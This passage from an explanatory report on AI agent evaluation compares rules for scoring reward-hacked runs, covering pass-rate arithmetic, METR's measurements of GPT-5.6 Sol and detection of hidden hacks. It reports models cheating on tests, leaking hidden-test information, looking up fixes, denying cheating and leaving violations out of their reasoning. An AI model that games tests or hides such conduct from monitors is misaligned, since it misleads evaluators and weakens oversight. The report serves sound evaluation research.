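An evaluator that finds hacks has to decide how to score them. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, with 40 honest passes, 30 honest failures and 30 passes by hacking. Its pass rate is 40% if hacks count as failures, 57% (40 of 70) if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if hacks count as passes.

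Readers usually want to know how often the agent would have passed if it couldn't hack. Let q be the share of the 30 hacked runs that it would have passed honestly. Then

honest pass rate = (40 + 30q) / 100

Counting hacks as failures assumes q is 0, and counting them as passes assumes q is 1. Dropping them assumes the agent would have done as well on the hacked tasks as on the others, which sets q to 0.57.

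The gap between the lowest and highest scores that different scoring rules give an agent always equals the share of its runs that passed by hacking. CAISI found a share of about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified, where the choice of rule hardly matters, but at 30% the choice can decide the ranking. The table shows three agents that could each solve 50 of 100 tasks without hacking.

| Agent | Hacks fail | Hacks dropped | Hacks pass |
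|---|---|---|---|
| Never hacks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hacks 30 tasks it can't solve | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| Hacks 30 tasks it could solve | 20% | 29% | 50% |

METR's standard method is to count hacks as failures. This scores the second agent correctly, and experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that agents do hack more when honest work is harder. It also suits a user who needs the work done and would reject a fake. But it badly underrates the third agent, and in a test of dangerous abilities, underrating an agent may be a worse mistake than overrating it.

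Dropping hacked runs makes sense when the hack is unrelated to the task's difficulty, for instance when a few tasks happened to include the answer. CAISI suggests discarding hacked runs when violations are rare and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common. Dropping them has the same problem as leaving out malformed output, because an agent can raise its average by hacking the tasks it would have failed.

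Dropping flagged runs can also remove most of the evidence. In *PostTrainBench*, Opus 4.6 made 12 runs on HumanEval, a programming test, with three runs for each of four base models. Eight of its 12 flags across the benchmark were on this test. If each flag belongs to a separate run, dropping the flagged runs would leave only four, three of them with SmolLM3-3B, a base model on which the judge never flagged Opus 4.6.

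Counting hacks as passes is the hardest treatment to defend for a leaderboard. CAISI's *Background* points out that loopholes put models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage. There is a better case for it when only the outcome matters. An attacker who wants a website offline doesn't care whether the agent used the intended vulnerability or crashed the server. Some hacks also require real skill, and the resulting score is at least an upper limit on what the agent could do without hacking.

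A better approach is to close the loophole and rerun the tasks, which gives an estimate of q. Jain's figures allow such an estimate for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It passed 87.1% of 731 tasks, or about 637, and about 401 of those passes came from lookups, leaving about 236 other passes and 94 failures.

| Treatment of the 401 lookups | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 32% |
| Drop | 72% |
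| Count as passes | 87% |
| Run again in the stricter harness | 73% |

Counting the lookups as failures would have understated the pass rate by about 40 points. If the other runs would have ended the same way in the stricter harness, Opus 4.8 could have fixed about 74% of the bugs by itself in the runs where it looked up the fix (q ≈ 0.74). Dropping only the lookup runs that passed gives a rate very close to the stricter harness's, partly by luck. If the evaluator also dropped the lookup runs that failed, the rate would rise to at least 75%.

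This value of q applies to one model on one benchmark. Looking up a fix takes little effort, so an agent may do it on easy tasks as readily as on hard ones. An agent that attacks the grader only after honest attempts fail would have a much lower q.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of how to treat cheating in scoring made the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

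METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It calculated this three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and the interval for the middle one extends to more than five years of full-time work. Unlike a pass rate, a time horizon has no upper limit. METR estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that rate crosses 50%. METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a model passes most of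 the longest tasks, honestly or not, the crossing point lies far beyond any task METR set. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. According to Transformer, METR's standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, the model would presumably rank above both. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

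Publishing all three estimates was the right decision, because readers who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval could not have known how much the result depended on one scoring choice.

### Undetected hacks and incomparable rates

Every figure from a real evaluation leaves out the hacks that nobody caught. METR tried its two detection methods, a monitoring model and a search for high scores, on the same set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitoring model found four hacks and the search found three, including two that both methods found. If the methods miss hacks independently, the likely total is 4 × 3 / 2, or six, so one hack escaped both. This estimate rests on very few hacks, and it is probably too low because a well-hidden hack would tend to escape both methods.

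Asking a model whether it cheated does not reliably reveal cheating. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

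AISI reads the logs by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Judging models are cheaper than human readers, but Adams and colleagues note that theirs catch only already known kinds of hack. A falling rate of detected hacks therefore does not necessarily mean that models are hacking less. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to hack in ways that the monitor misses.

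Rates from different evaluators aren't comparable either. AISI counts attempts, while Hamin and Edelman count only passes that resulted from cheating. If an agent tried to cheat in 12% of runs and a quarter of the attempts worked, AISI's method would give 12% and Hamin and Edelman's would give 3%. Jain's 63% is a share of successful runs, so it isn't comparable with either. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure for the SWE-Marathon benchmark, where the agent bypassed the verifier in 10.2% of runs.

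Even if evaluators shared one definition, they would also have to test under the same conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, which gave its agents more opportunities to look up the answers, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow access, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading logs that other evaluators had published.
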